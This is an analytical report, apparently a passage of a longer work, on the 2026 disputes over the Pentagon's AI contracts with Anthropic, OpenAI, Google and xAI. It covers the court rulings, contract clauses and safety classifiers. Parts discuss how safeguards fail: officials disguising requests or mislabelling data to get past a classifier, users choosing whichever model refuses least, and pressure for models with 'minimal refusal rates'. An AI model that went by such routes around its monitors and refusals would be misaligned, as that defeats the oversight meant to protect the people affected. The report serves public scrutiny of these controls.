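| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
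| --- | --- | --- |
| Who may pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person may do | Sabotage a system, maliciously introduce unwanted functions or otherwise "subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously introduce unwanted functions, extract data or otherwise "manipulate" it |
| What the government may do | Exclude a supplier from certain national security systems | Bar an agency's contracts with a supplier, and subcontracts that use it for the agency's work |
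| Court that ruled | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August | Lawful, 25 September |

On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case, according to its case record. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the department obtains AI during an active war.

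At the hearing on 19 May, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, both Trump appointees, stressed how unpredictable AI models are. Rao called the technology a "fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The competing models that the department was buying are also unpredictable black boxes.

Katsas and Rao ruled for the department on 25 September, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) describes the majority's reading of the statute. CCIA is a technology trade association that had joined a brief supporting Anthropic, so it is not neutral, but it quotes the opinion at the important points. The majority took "manipulate" to mean skillfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to allow it.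 It considered what Anthropic does, "not *why* Anthropic does it", so neither word requires a bad motive or deception.

From those definitions, the majority reasoned that Anthropic could use the restrictions it trains into Claude to control how the product worked and deny the department some of its functions. The majority deferred to Hegseth on how serious a risk this posed because it considered that a national security judgment.

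The majority also rejected the constitutional claims. It held that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the department considered essential, not for supporting AI regulation. On due process, it found that the department had notified the company promptly and then given it a fair opportunity to contest the decision. Section 4713 normally requires notice beforehand, but an agency head may delay it when an urgent national security interest requires immediate action.

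The statutes' different wording partly explains the disagreement with Lin. "Any person" is broader than "an adversary", and "manipulate" is more neutral than "subvert". But both courts applied the same First Amendment, and on that issue the judges drew opposite conclusions about why the government had acted. Lin was also judging a government-wide ban and a contractor boycott, which are much harder to explain as a response to one contract dispute than an exclusion from the Pentagon's own supply chain.

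Henderson used the same methods of interpretation as the majority, along with the history of the act, and reached the opposite conclusion. In her view, Congress was concerned with "nefarious actors" who commit deliberate subversion through deception, and Anthropic was not one of them. She warned that under the majority's definition, a contractor able and willing to enforce restrictions that the department considers unreasonable would be "not only a risk but a certainty".

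The text offers some support to each side. Congress attached "maliciously" to only one item in its list, which suggests that the others do not require malice. But "otherwise manipulate" comes at the end of a list that begins with sabotage, and people would not normally say that a supplier is manipulating its product when it openly states its terms. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words indicate which threats it had in mind.

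On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the panel or the full court. It argued that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reported. It also argued that Hegseth had skipped the notice Congress required. The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. His prediction rests on a small sample of three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that favored the executive branch.

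### What a supplier can still refuse

After both rulings, a company can still decline to sell its model to the Pentagon, but neither court ruled on Hegseth's threat to compel Anthropic under the Defense Production Act.

Selling a model with limits attached has become riskier. Before the dispute, a supplier that insisted on limits could expect at worst to lose the contract. Under the majority's reading, the department may also bar other contractors from using that supplier in their work for the department. A small company that supplies a translation model for a larger firm's product could lose that business too if it kept a restriction the department disliked. Customers may also drop a supplier before anyone orders them to. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at Blank Rome suggested that contractors assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products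 entirely.

Removing the limits from the contract might not be enough, because the majority also relied on restrictions that Anthropic had trained into the model. Other frontier developers also train their models to refuse some requests. If a trained refusal can count as manipulation, the department could probably exclude any of these companies, and the choice would be largely the secretary's. He would still have to state in writing that the exclusion was necessary and that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. But a court that defers to him on national security is unlikely to examine those statements closely.

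The ruling may also make contractors more careful about publicizing disputes with the department, a possibility raised in Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech*. The limits Anthropic defended became a public issue partly because Amodei wrote about them, and a quieter supplier might have given them up without voters or Congress knowing.

Lin's ruling still prevents the government from enforcing the blanket federal ban or Hegseth's boycott, so a military supplier can use Claude for its unrelated business. But Section 4713 gives its powers to agency heads generally, so the head of a civilian agency could also try to exclude Anthropic. The government has also appealed Lin's temporary March order, and the appeals court for the western states put that case on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

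A supplier that wants both Pentagon business and some influence over how its model behaves therefore has reason to accept the "all lawful purposes" clause and look for safeguards elsewhere. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the department's break with Anthropic.

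## OpenAI's classified contract: company safeguards and the request for fewer refusals

OpenAI accepted the "all lawful purposes" clause that Anthropic had refused, yet it announced almost the same limits on what the Pentagon could do with its models. Microsoft already offered those models in its top-secret cloud, but before the agreement OpenAI itself had provided its services only for unclassified government work, according to *Is OpenAI's Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* (Glover, 2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced the agreement on 27 February 2026. The company published a description and a few clauses the next day and kept the rest of the contract private.

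OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three red lines. The Pentagon may not use OpenAI's technology for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring. Anthropic had insisted on only the first two.

### The safeguards OpenAI described

OpenAI planned to enforce the red lines mainly through what it calls its safety stack, a set of technical controls that includes classifiers. The company said it would run and update these classifiers itself. It would offer the models only through the cloud, so the department could not install them on "edge" devices such as drones. Cleared OpenAI engineers would help officials use the models, and cleared safety researchers would be "in the loop". Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026), citing a source familiar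 with the company's ideas, suggests that OpenAI had wanted similar safeguards before it signed.

On this description, OpenAI has more control over its models than Anthropic had over Claude Gov, whose monitor could not block anything. An OpenAI classifier could block a forbidden request as it arrived, and the company could adjust the classifier after learning of a new way around it. OpenAI said the arrangement would let it "independently verify" that nobody crossed the red lines.

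OpenAI did not explain how this would work on an isolated network. A cleared employee would have to bring in each update or pass it to the cloud provider, and officials would presumably want to test it first. OpenAI also has not said who approves updates or who reads the alerts.

Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI would enforce its red lines partly through systems it had not yet built. Days after the announcement, Connie LaRossa, who leads OpenAI's US national security policy, said the terms of the safeguards "are still being negotiated". The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"* reports that the two sides had three months to settle open questions, including the technical mechanisms.

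OpenAI's main argument about weapons is that a fully autonomous weapon needs a model on board, so a model restricted to the cloud cannot power one. A drone that loses its radio link would have to carry its own model. But according to Glover, an unnamed source told The Verge that much of the work before a strike, such as identifying and tracking targets, can happen in the cloud. A cloud model could pick targets from surveillance video and send the coordinates to a drone that flies there by itself. Keeping the model in the cloud also does nothing to prevent surveillance of a whole population, which needs a data center anyway.

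### The published clauses

OpenAI's red lines are flat prohibitions, whereas most of the clauses it published apply only where some other rule already does.

| Subject | Limit in the published text | Origin of the limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Autonomous weapons | The model may not "independently direct" them where law, regulation or department policy requires human control | Existing law and Pentagon policy |
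| Other high-stakes decisions | The model may not take over decisions for which the same rules require human approval | Existing law and Pentagon policy |
| Private information in intelligence work | The department must follow the Fourth Amendment, two surveillance and security statutes, a presidential order and its own directives | Existing law and Pentagon policy |
| Monitoring of Americans | No "unconstrained" monitoring of their private information, "as consistent with these authorities" | Mostly existing law |
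| Domestic law enforcement | None, except where the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts the military's role in policing, and other laws permit it | Existing law |
| Domestic surveillance (added 2 March) | No intentional surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought from companies | Partly OpenAI's own |

If no rule required human control over a system that shoots down incoming missiles, OpenAI's red line would still keep its model from directing that system, but the weapons clause would not. The contract also cites Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, but the published sentence mentions only the directive's requirement to test such systems thoroughly before deployment.

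Lawfare points out that when a contract defines its limits by outside rules, the Pentagon is left to interpret them. The clauses still have some value, because if the department broke one of those rules using an OpenAI model, it would also breach the contract, and OpenAI says it could then terminate. Without the clauses, OpenAI might have to leave the matter to courts and inspectors.

The new wording of 2 March followed a public backlash, and Altman conceded that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". The original text protected only "private information", which may not include the location records that data brokers sell. The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026) recounts that the Defense Intelligence Agency had bought such records on Americans without a warrant, with its lawyers' approval. The new wording therefore appears to prohibit a practice the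 Pentagon considered lawful, which makes it the clearest case of OpenAI adding a limit of its own.

But it covers only "intentional" surveillance and "deliberate" tracking. When an intelligence agency targets foreigners and also picks up Americans' messages, it calls this incidental collection and regards it as legal. An analyst who asked a model to sort 2 million intercepted messages might not count as deliberately monitoring the Americans who sent some of them. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, doubted that the Pentagon would call it surveillance if officials used the model to build dossiers on citizens from federal and commercial databases. Carson co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds, but he is right that the term is undefined.

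### The exclusion of the NSA

OpenAI also announced on 2 March that the department had "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the company's services. This promise is not in the two sentences of new contract language that OpenAI published. Alan Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department lawyer, told The Intercept that a real exclusion would be in the contract.

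OpenAI wrote that serving those agencies would require "a new agreement". Altman, quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), said it would require "a follow-on modification" to the existing one. A modification could be quick, since the two sides had just agreed on one within three days of signing. Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, said she would want to work with the NSA if the right safeguards were in place.

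The exclusion also does not cover some organizations that work closely with the intelligence agencies. Poulson, in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed*, found that OpenAI had a $3.5 million contract with the military's cyberwarfare command when it made the announcement. Paul Nakasone, a member of OpenAI's board, had previously led both that command and the NSA. The contract does not contradict OpenAI's statement, because Cyber Command is a military command, not an intelligence agency, and the record on HigherGov (2025), a procurement database, describes the work as "AI platform training". Still, a reader of the announcement could easily have assumed that OpenAI was less involved in this kind of work.

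### Whether a change in the law would loosen the limits

OpenAI claims its contract refers to surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today", so the department would have to follow the current standards even if it or Congress relaxed them. This matters most for Pentagon policy, because Hegseth can change Directive 3000.09 without asking Congress.

Little in the published text supports the claim. The only date in the text is the directive's, 25 January 2023, which appears in the sentence about testing. The weapons clause is undated and applies "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". If Hegseth rewrote the policy next year to let a class of drones fire without human approval, the clause, on its most natural reading, would no longer cover those drones. *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (2026) also objects that the contract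 describes the directive without incorporating it, and so creates no separate duty to follow the 2023 version.

Mulligan has said that OpenAI intended the reference to applicable law to mean the law at the time of signing. Contracts are not usually read that way, according to *All Lawful Use*, and one side's intention is weak evidence unless the other side shared it. The unpublished parts of the contract could contain a clause that fixes the law as of signing, in which case OpenAI would be right. But OpenAI did not publish such a clause when critics questioned its claim, though it had a strong reason to.

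### Anthropic's criticism and OpenAI's reply

Amodei attacked the agreement in a memo to his staff, which The Information published on 4 March. He estimated that safeguards of this kind were "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater" in military use. A model lacks the information to determine whether a person will review its answer before a weapon fires, or whether the records in front of it belong to Americans. An analyst could also upload the phone contacts of a protest group in Ohio and label them a foreign spy network, and neither the model nor a classifier could easily detect the false label.

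Amodei soon apologized for the memo's tone and said it did not reflect his "careful or considered views" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo calling OpenAI staff ‘gullible’*). The memo's technical argument is still sound, although it applies equally to anything Anthropic trained Claude to refuse. The percentages are only a guess. A classifier would probably catch an official who openly asked for files on journalists, and having to disguise the request might deter some people.

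Mulligan replied that critics put too much faith in usage policies. By her account, the department had told OpenAI that it could build its models however it liked and let them refuse whatever it liked, so long as it did not try to govern military operations through a usage policy. She argued that technical controls are often more reliable than contract clauses. She has a point, since Anthropic could do little to enforce its usage policy for Claude Gov.

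OpenAI also claimed that its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's. In *A Tale of Three Contracts*, thezvi objected that Claude Gov also had classifiers that could refuse requests and engineers who could monitor queries. The California district court later found otherwise on both points. These findings support OpenAI's criticism of Anthropic's arrangement, but they are not evidence that OpenAI's own safeguards work.

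The department's willingness to sign is harder to explain. Amodei wrote that near the end of the talks, the department offered to accept Anthropic's terms if the company deleted a phrase about the "analysis of bulk acquired data". Days later, it gave OpenAI a clause on commercially acquired data. Amodei blamed politics, noting that OpenAI's president had donated heavily to Trump's cause and Anthropic had not. Another possible explanation is the wording of OpenAI's clause, since a ban on "deliberate" surveillance leaves officials more room than a ban on analyzing bulk data.

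### The contracts released in September

The Intercept, which is also suing OpenAI over copyright, obtained more than 400 pages of Pentagon contract documents through a freedom-of-information lawsuit. It worked with Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a nonprofit that posted the documents online. The documents cover agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) dates these agreements to July 2025.

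Each agreement was worth up to $200 million, but the department committed only about $2 million to OpenAI at the time of the award, according to HigherGov. The companies were to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to "warfighting". When OpenAI announced its contract in 2025, it required every use to be consistent with its usage policies, but eight months later it accepted use for "all lawful purposes".

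All four contracts provide for an exchange of information. The Pentagon could give the companies test data, briefings on military missions and threats, and its plans for adopting AI. In return, the companies would comment on its AI strategy, brief it on how their models perform and forecast the risks of future ones. They would also send engineers and policy experts to "tabletop exercises", in which participants talk through an invented crisis.

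These terms give developers some influence over what the military wants from AI and a general idea of how the military uses it, but they do not let a developer see what a particular analyst asked a model. They also make the Pentagon rely partly on its suppliers to warn it about their own products. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, criticized this as a conflict of interest.

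The most important document for assessing OpenAI's claims is the amendment of 27 February, which extended its work to classified networks. The government redacted the amendment's entire "System Oversight" section. That section may contain the rules on classifiers, logs and safety researchers that OpenAI described, or it may describe oversight by the department alone.

The readable part of the amendment provides for OpenAI engineers to work inside the military, where they help government employees set up and use the system. They may work as close to operations as the combatant commands, the headquarters that run US forces in each region. They might well notice misuse there, but the text does not require them to look for it.

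### The "minimal refusal rates" text

Amendment P00003, one of the released documents, required OpenAI to test and refine "OpenAI Mission Models". It defined them as models designed for national security that "have minimal refusal rates". A separate document, which OpenAI and the government both signed on 6 February, indicates that OpenAI agreed to P00003 that day. The dispute is about whether that definition was in the version OpenAI agreed to.

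OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans told The Intercept that the document appeared to be an earlier draft from the Pentagon, that OpenAI had rejected the language requesting fewer refusals, and that the Pentagon had agreed to remove it (*The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, 2026). But The Intercept had requested only final contracts, and nothing in the released files was marked as a draft.

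The government changed its account. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon first confirmed that the document was the signed version. Hours later, after reporters contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told them to disregard that confirmation. A Pentagon official, Trevor Tiedeman, suggested it might be a draft and promised a full explanation, then stopped answering. Days later the lawyer said it was not the final version and that the correct one would follow, but gave no definite date.

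The Pentagon's eventual statement was narrower than OpenAI's. Its spokesperson said the phrase does not appear in any "active" contract with OpenAI, which would be true even if the department had signed a contract containing it on 6 February and replaced that contract three weeks later. Evans said OpenAI had never agreed to such language. The executed P00003 would show whether Evans is right, but the department had not released it when The Intercept published its report.

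A mix-up of drafts is plausible, since large agencies do release the wrong file. The lawyer's first confirmation is perhaps only weak evidence against this, because the lawyer may have relied on the same mislabeled file.

Even by OpenAI's account, the department asked for a model that would rarely refuse. This is hard to reconcile with Mulligan's statement in March that the department "was not asking us to modify how our models behave", unless she meant only the last round of talks. The amendment of 27 February also has a section on testing and refining Mission Models, so the project continued regardless of what happened to the definition. The government redacted the text of that section.

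Khlaaf took "minimal refusal" to mean a model with few or no safeguards. The phrase could also mean a model that avoids needless refusals, such as those that frustrated the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The public ChatGPT declines to rank targets for drone strikes, and a military customer would presumably want that refusal removed under either reading. OpenAI's promise not to supply "guardrails off" models does not rule out one that refuses much less than the public version. No outsider has shown that OpenAI delivered such a model, or has measured how often it refuses.

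### Who holds the four powers, and what outsiders can check

| Power | Who appears to hold it | What an outsider can check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Setting behavior | OpenAI, with pressure from the department for fewer refusals | That the department asked, which OpenAI confirms; not how the models behave |
| Granting access | The department; OpenAI says it must agree before intelligence agencies can join | Some separate contracts, such as Cyber Command's; not the NSA exclusion |
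| Observing use | The department, and OpenAI too if its description is accurate | Only that a section on oversight exists |
| Stopping use | The department; OpenAI claims it can block requests and end the contract after a breach | Neither of OpenAI's claims |

Outsiders can see that the published clauses are weaker than the red lines, but they cannot test the technical safeguards, which OpenAI presents as the stronger protection. The contracts are also hard to find. Poulson explains that the Pentagon buys much of its AI through a type of agreement that agencies don't have to list on the main public spending website.

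If OpenAI's account of its safety stack is accurate, it can interrupt classified work in a way that Anthropic could not. On 2 March, the day OpenAI announced its additional terms, Emil Michael signed the memorandum warning that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation. Perhaps the department trusted OpenAI with the ability to interrupt its work because OpenAI had accepted the "all lawful purposes" clause. Otherwise, OpenAI's control is probably weaker than it claims. According to a CNBC report cited by The Intercept, Altman told employees that Hegseth would have the final say over how the Pentagon used the technology. That makes the second explanation somewhat more likely.

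OpenAI said it had asked the department to offer the same terms to every AI company. Biddle found no oversight section in the documents for Google and xAI, but The Intercept was still waiting for their classified agreements.

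## Google, xAI and the Pentagon's move to several suppliers

The Pentagon had just reached a deal with xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, when Hegseth told Amodei on 24 February that no other vendor had raised Anthropic's concerns. Axios had reported on 23 February that xAI would let the department use its Grok models in classified systems, according to a letter to Hegseth from Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026). OpenAI signed a deal with the Pentagon later that week, and Google signed one in late April.

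These companies' models replaced Claude on classified networks. Claude was never on GenAI.mil, the unclassified portal, because the dispute ended plans to put it there. Complaints or praise about the portal are therefore weak evidence about the classified systems, and vice versa.

### Eight companies and three frontier developers

On 1 May the Department of War announced agreements with eight companies for "lawful operational use" of their technology on classified networks. Its *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists SpaceX (which now includes xAI), OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The agreements cover Impact Level 6 and the more restricted Level 7. The department named warfighting, intelligence and office work as purposes, but Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) found it unclear how officials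 would use the tools.

Of the department's eight suppliers, only OpenAI, Google and xAI are established developers of frontier models. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle mainly provide cloud services for this kind of work, and NVIDIA is mainly a chipmaker. Reflection had not yet released a model publicly, as Warren pointed out in July when she asked why the department had chosen it. Microsoft's top-secret service would be a poor fallback if the department fell out with OpenAI, because the service's main attraction is its access to OpenAI's models.

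An agreement does not prove that anyone is using a model, and the public evidence of classified use is better for OpenAI and xAI than for Google. The military had already deployed OpenAI's and SpaceX's tools before May, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work*. In September, Emil Michael described how users of one classified system compared ChatGPT and Grok, but he did not mention anyone there using Google's Gemini.

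### Google's reported terms

The details of Google's contract are classified. Most of what the public knows about them comes from The Information, which relied on an anonymous source. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) confirmed through its own source that the agreement allows "all lawful use".

The Jerusalem Post, citing the same report, said Google must help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks. Suppose an analyst asks Gemini to rank buildings for an air strike, and a filter against violent content blocks the answer. The department could ask for a less sensitive filter, and Google would have to help. A refusal that Gemini learned in training would be harder to remove, because it is in the model's weights. The reported duty does not clearly cover retraining, though "safety settings" is vague enough that the department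 might argue it does.

OpenAI claims "full discretion" over its own safety mechanisms, and Axios described Google's contract as reportedly more permissive. If both accounts are accurate, the Pentagon can require Google to loosen a safety control but can only ask OpenAI to do so. However, the first account is OpenAI's description of its own contract and the second is a leak about Google's, so the real difference may be smaller.

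Under the reported contract, the system also "should not be used" for mass surveillance of Americans or autonomous weapons without "appropriate human oversight and control", according to CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster quoting The Information. Contract lawyers who want a firm prohibition usually write "shall not", and "should not" is closer to advice. The oversight condition can be read as applying to surveillance as well as weapons. On that reading, mass surveillance of Americans would be acceptable if a suitable person supervised it, an exception that neither Anthropic's limit nor OpenAI's red line contained.

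Google's sentence covers more than OpenAI's weapons clause in one respect, since it specifically mentions target selection, which a model can do from the cloud. But the agreement gives Google no veto over how the government uses the technology, according to Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal*.

In 2018, protests by Google's employees led the company to give up its work on Project Maven, in which the Pentagon used AI to analyze drone footage for targeting. Close to 600 employees signed an open letter against the new deal, Fortune (2026) reported, but this time the company's leaders went ahead.

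### What is known about xAI's terms

Fortune reported that xAI, like OpenAI and Google, had agreed to let its models be used for "any lawful purpose". Little else about xAI's classified agreement is public. Warren asked the department how the terms xAI accepted in February differed from those of the May agreements, and complained that Congress had received no meaningful details about any of the contracts.

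The Google and xAI files released by September have no oversight section, but they also omit the classified agreements, so they do not show whether either company can monitor classified use. Biddle reported that, according to the files, Google was supposed to lead seminars on "responsible AI" and brief officials on how adversaries use the technology.

| Term | OpenAI | Google | xAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
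| Permitted use | "All lawful purposes" | "Any lawful government purpose" | "Any lawful purpose", according to Fortune |
| Surveillance and autonomous weapons | Clauses that mostly follow existing law, with an added limit on surveillance of Americans | "Should not be used for" either without appropriate human oversight | Not public |
| Safety filters | OpenAI claims full discretion | Google must help adjust them on request | Not public |
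| Main evidence | Clauses OpenAI published and a redacted contract | An anonymous source's account to The Information | Press reports |

### The migration from Claude

The Pentagon could not replace Claude quickly. In mid-March its chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said the Pentagon would need more than a month to start moving off the Anthropic products it was using in operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Biddle cites a Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command had used Claude in the bombing of Iran, including to identify targets, despite Hegseth's ban.

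On 10 September, Michael estimated that about 90% of the classified work had moved and said the work on Palantir's software had moved "months ago". This included the Maven Smart System, which the military uses for intelligence and targeting. Vincent reported that Michael expected the remaining classified work to move by the end of the month. Michael did not define the 90%, which could refer to systems, users or the amount of computing. If it refers to systems, the remaining 10% could include some of the most important ones, since the systems most deeply tied to Claude would probably take longest to change.

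Judge Lin's ruling in August did not stop the migration, because she had left the department free to choose other vendors. In October Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said that Claude had "already been replaced" with no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Palantir sold Claude to the military as part of its own products and now sells competing models the same way, so Sankar had an interest in saying the change caused no disruption. But his claim fits Michael's timetable and the BBC's report of about a week earlier. The migration was probably complete or nearly complete by mid-October.

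It had taken about seven months from Trump's order. During that time the department depended on a supplier it had declared a security risk, which is a strong practical argument for having alternatives ready.

### Michael's case against relying on one model

Michael said relying on a single model was a mistake "independent of whether we had a dispute with Anthropic". His main concern was that the leading model changes every month, perhaps every week, and troops would be stuck with an inferior tool if the Pentagon's only model fell behind. He also argued that different models suit different missions. He said Maven users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Anthropic's model, and found Grok much faster than both.

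Michael had led the department's negotiations with Anthropic and offered no test results, so his report of users' preferences deserves some skepticism. Users may also have compared a recent ChatGPT with an old Claude, because the department decides when new versions enter its networks and had little reason to approve them for a product it was removing.

Michael's general argument for variety is convincing, but it also supports keeping Claude as one of several models. Excluding a leading developer makes it harder for the department to use whichever model is best in a given month. Michael therefore has to justify excluding Anthropic on the basis of the alleged security risk.

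### GenAI.mil, ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government

The unclassified portal opened on 9 December 2025 with only Gemini. Two months later it had passed one million unique users, according to the Department of War's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*. TechRadar's *Pentagon launches ChatGPT and Grok models for 'warfighter needs'* reported 1.7 million in September.

These figures suggest wide but fairly light use. The department announced on 1 May that 1.3 million people had entered "tens of millions" of prompts in five months. If the total was between 20 million and 100 million, the average user entered only about 15 to 77 prompts. Some of this work still matters for oversight. In June, Pentagon officials boasted of using AI to write reports to Congress (Hale, 2026, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*).

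OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for sensitive unclassified data on 31 August, later than planned. Work had begun in February, and in June an OpenAI official expected it to launch in early July. According to Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026), the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs much of the Pentagon's computing, first builds a separate environment for the model. The National Security Agency then looks for ways that attackers could break in or the model could escape. A former defense official who had worked on such tests called the process "arduous".

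The word "Mil" may refer more to this environment than to the model. The Department of War promised users a "familiar commercial experience" with chats, files, projects and custom GPTs (versions of ChatGPT that users set up for particular tasks). Grok for Government has fast and expert modes, saved projects and reusable "playbooks", according to the Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*. Officials suggested using both products for tasks such as planning disaster response, reconciling supply records and market research. The commercial versions would rarely refuse such requests, so there was less need for the kind of tuning Anthropic did for Claude Gov. No published refusal rates show whether OpenAI or xAI did any such tuning.

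OpenAI and Pentagon officials told Nextgov that they did not want to use the portal's models for combat, but that intention would not stop a user from trying. The ban on classified data is probably a stronger barrier, because the plans and intelligence needed for a strike are usually secret.

### When privileged access means less capability

The official who compared 20 minutes at home with four hours at work was talking about GenAI.mil. At home the official paid for Claude, made by Anthropic, the only leading developer the Pentagon had excluded. But the official mainly blamed the portal's lack of connections to other software, including the lack of an API, which would let other programs send requests to a model. Someone who wants a summary of 50 emails must copy them into the portal by hand, which takes time that the same model could save if it were connected and could find and read the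 emails itself.

The official also complained of being unable to build agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks. Yet the department claimed in May that users had deployed "hundreds of thousands of agents", and in July its AI office was training sailors to build them. Perhaps the department counts simple assistants that people set up inside the portal, while the official meant software that can act across several systems. Permissions may also differ between offices.

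Delay is another drawback. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) was published on 9 February, and department staff waited almost seven months for a product that any civilian could already use.

The official's estimate is not evidence about classified systems, which may have even fewer connections to everyday software but give a model access to intelligence that no civilian has. An analyst studying satellite images cannot do that work at home, though someone preparing a travel form may well be better off there.

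### Whether several suppliers disperse control

Having several suppliers does spread the power to set a model's behavior among developers. If one developer trained a flaw or a hidden bias into its model, the problem would no longer affect all of the department's classified work. Analysts could also ask two models the same question and investigate when the answers differ. If one developer withheld its next version, the department could move the work to another developer's model.

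But the same arrangement makes each developer's limits easier to avoid. If three models each refuse an improper request 80% of the time, and their refusals are independent, all three will refuse it only about 51% of the time. Developers train their models in similar ways, so refusals probably overlap and the real drop would be smaller. Still, an official who can choose freely among models can do whatever the most permissive one allows.

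Replacing Anthropic took seven months, which gave the company some leverage even after the Pentagon had decided to remove it. A supplier that objected now would have less, because the Pentagon has approved alternatives on the same networks. Warren cites a New York Times report that officials hoped the May agreements would push Anthropic to drop its reservations about "any lawful use". But Anthropic kept its limits and lost the work, so those limits no longer constrain the Pentagon's classified use of AI.

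Competition can sometimes make terms stricter. OpenAI added its clause on surveillance of Americans after a public backlash in which critics could compare the company with Anthropic. But two months later, Google reportedly agreed to weaker language, and its employees' protest did not change the outcome. The effect seems to depend on public attention, which classified contracts do not easily attract.

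Suppliers could recover some leverage by insisting on the same terms, which OpenAI says it asked the department to offer. But secrecy makes this difficult, because companies cannot tell whether they are holding out alone if they do not know what their competitors accepted. Warren asked whether all eight agreements had identical wording, and whether the department had offered any of the companies narrower terms that it had not offered Anthropic.

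The department also remains dependent on the companies whose platforms carry the models. Palantir kept its place on Maven while the models inside it changed, so replacing Claude did not reduce the military's reliance on Palantir. Officials and contractors who run such a platform can change what it will do by switching to a model that refuses fewer requests, without asking any developer to retrain a model. Warren asked the department how it decides which model to use for which task.

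## Mythos at the NSA and the White House's power over access

While the Pentagon was trying to remove Claude from its classified networks, its own National Security Agency (NSA) was adopting a stronger Anthropic model. The NSA was using Mythos Preview by mid-April 2026, according to two sources in Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026), and one source said that other parts of the department were using it too. At the time, government lawyers were arguing in court that Anthropic's products endangered national security. The NSA's choice suggests that the people who needed the model considered the risk manageable, but it does not refute the lawyers' argument, because an agency may buy from a supplier it distrusts if nobody else sells anything comparable.

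On 17 April Amodei discussed the government's use of Mythos with Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Over the next few months the White House, the Treasury and the Commerce Department all gained a say in who could use the most capable models.

### A stronger model for selected users

Anthropic trained Claude Gov for government work, but agencies were interested in Mythos Preview because it was more capable than other models, especially at finding flaws in software. Anthropic considered that ability too dangerous for a general release, so in April it gave the model to about 40 organizations through Project Glasswing. Most of them used it to look for weaknesses in their own systems. Anthropic publicly named only 12 of them. The NSA's British counterparts got access through the UK's AI Security Institute.

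The program later grew to roughly 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) puts the number at about 200 firms in June, including Apple, Cisco and Nvidia. Westword reported that the White House objected when Anthropic wanted to add organizations in the spring, so officials were trying to influence the list of users before any order gave them a formal role.

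In June Anthropic released a newer model in two forms. The public got Fable 5, which passes questions about cybersecurity and biology to Opus 4.8. Mythos 5, intended for a limited group of institutions, is the same model without some of those safeguards. If a hospital's security team asked Fable 5 to find exploitable flaws in its patient database, Opus 4.8 would answer, while a Glasswing member asking Mythos 5 the same question would get the stronger model's answer.

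### From defense to offense at the NSA

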